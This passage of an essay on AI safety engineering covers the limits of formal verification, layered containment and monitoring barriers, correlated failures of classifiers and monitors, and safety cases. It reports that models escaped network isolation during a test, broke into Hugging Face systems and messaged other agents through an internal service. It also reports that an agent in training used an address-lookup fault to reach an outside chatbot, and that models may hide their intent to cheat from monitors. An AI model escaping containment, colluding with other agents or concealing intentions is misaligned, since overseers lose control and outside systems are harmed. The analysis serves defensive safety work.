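The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't require knowing how the AI chose the dose, which nobody can read from a neural network's weights. But the patient may have gone running, so that one unit now lowers the level by 6 points. The verifier would then approve a dangerous dose even though its proof was valid. The developers could widen the range to cover runners, but the pump would then give no insulin at a level of 9, and most patients would go without treatment they need.

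Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the dangers that worry people most. Andrew Dickson made this case in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, a verifier would need a far more accurate model of the human body than any that exists, along with precise measurements of each person exposed to it.

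The plan's supporters can reply that the world model only has to contain the effects that are relevant to the specification, with cautious estimates where knowledge is poor. This works well for a pump or a factory robot, because engineers can list most of those effects. It works less well for a general assistant that writes code and gives advice to millions of people, because the assistant's harmful effects depend on what those people do next.

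Since then, there has been more progress on proofs than on world models. AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software, as they did for lean-zip. Learned world models are much less mature. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a "vision" of models that an AI could learn and a verifier could analyse, though it cites methods that measure how far a learned model departs from its environment. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, draws on 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because mistakes in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

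For now, formal verification is more useful for the software around an AI model than for the model itself. A sandbox is ordinary code, and engineers can specify what it must block. seL4 protected Boeing's helicopter in the same way.

### Barriers made from similar models

Weapons designers need barriers whose behaviour they understand and whose failures are independent. OpenAI also relies on several barriers, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring its behaviour. During research OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

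OpenAI strengthened these measures after a failure in July. During a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software components, and used the same service to leave messages for other AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. One overlooked path defeated two barriers, like the charred circuit boards in Sandia's fire tests.

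The barriers worked better in September, when an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent a question to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then added blocks at two independent layers.

It has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if researchers have not included a stop function in their programs. If the control system breaks down, the models' output stops too, on the same principle as the weak link in a warhead.

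The barriers made from neural networks are harder to trust. Engineers know roughly when a capacitor will melt, but they cannot predict which unfamiliar input will fool a classifier. A developer may also build the classifier and the monitor from models much like the one they guard, with similar training data, so all three may fail on the same prompt. Buying the monitor from another company may not help enough. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

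How well monitoring works also depends partly on the model being monitored. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Training the model not to write down such intentions would make the monitor less effective.

Unlike a fire, an attacker can search for one prompt that gets past both the model and the classifier. But developers have an advantage over weapons designers because they can test the model and classifier together millions of times without destroying anything. They can collect the attacks that beat the model and measure how many also beat the classifier, instead of assuming the two fail independently and multiplying their failure rates. This gives a direct estimate of how often both fail against known kinds of attack, but not against new ones.

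Barriers are most likely to fail independently if they are of different kinds. Disconnecting a network cable blocks internet access through it whatever a prompt says, and a person who must approve a payment does not share a classifier's training data, though people make their own mistakes. Such barriers suit research better than public use, because customers want models that can reach the internet and act without waiting for permission.

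### Safety cases

None of these methods covers a whole AI system, so developers have to combine partial evidence. Safety cases, such as the one Google DeepMind wrote about scheming, are meant to do this. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough.

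A safety case for a training run might claim that the model will not do serious damage over the internet. Three smaller claims could support this one: that the network has no route out, that a monitor would detect any escape within 15 minutes, and that the model could do little harm in the time it takes to stop it. Security engineers can try to disprove the first claim, drills can test the second, and tests of the model's abilities can provide evidence about the third. Separating the claims shows reviewers what to challenge. In September the first claim would have been false, and the third would have had to cover the harm the model could do in more than two hours.

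OpenAI published early guidelines on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because more capable models bring new complexity. In November OpenAI made safety cases part of its risk management process and introduced two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

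A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the fire hazard. They had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and they wrote the safety case to confirm that assumption.

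The remedy is to have someone try to refute the case. US law already requires the nuclear weapons laboratories to do this every year. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders can challenge the case more independently, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. OpenAI's embedded assessors could do the same for its safety cases if the company gives them the evidence behind each claim and lets them publish their objections.
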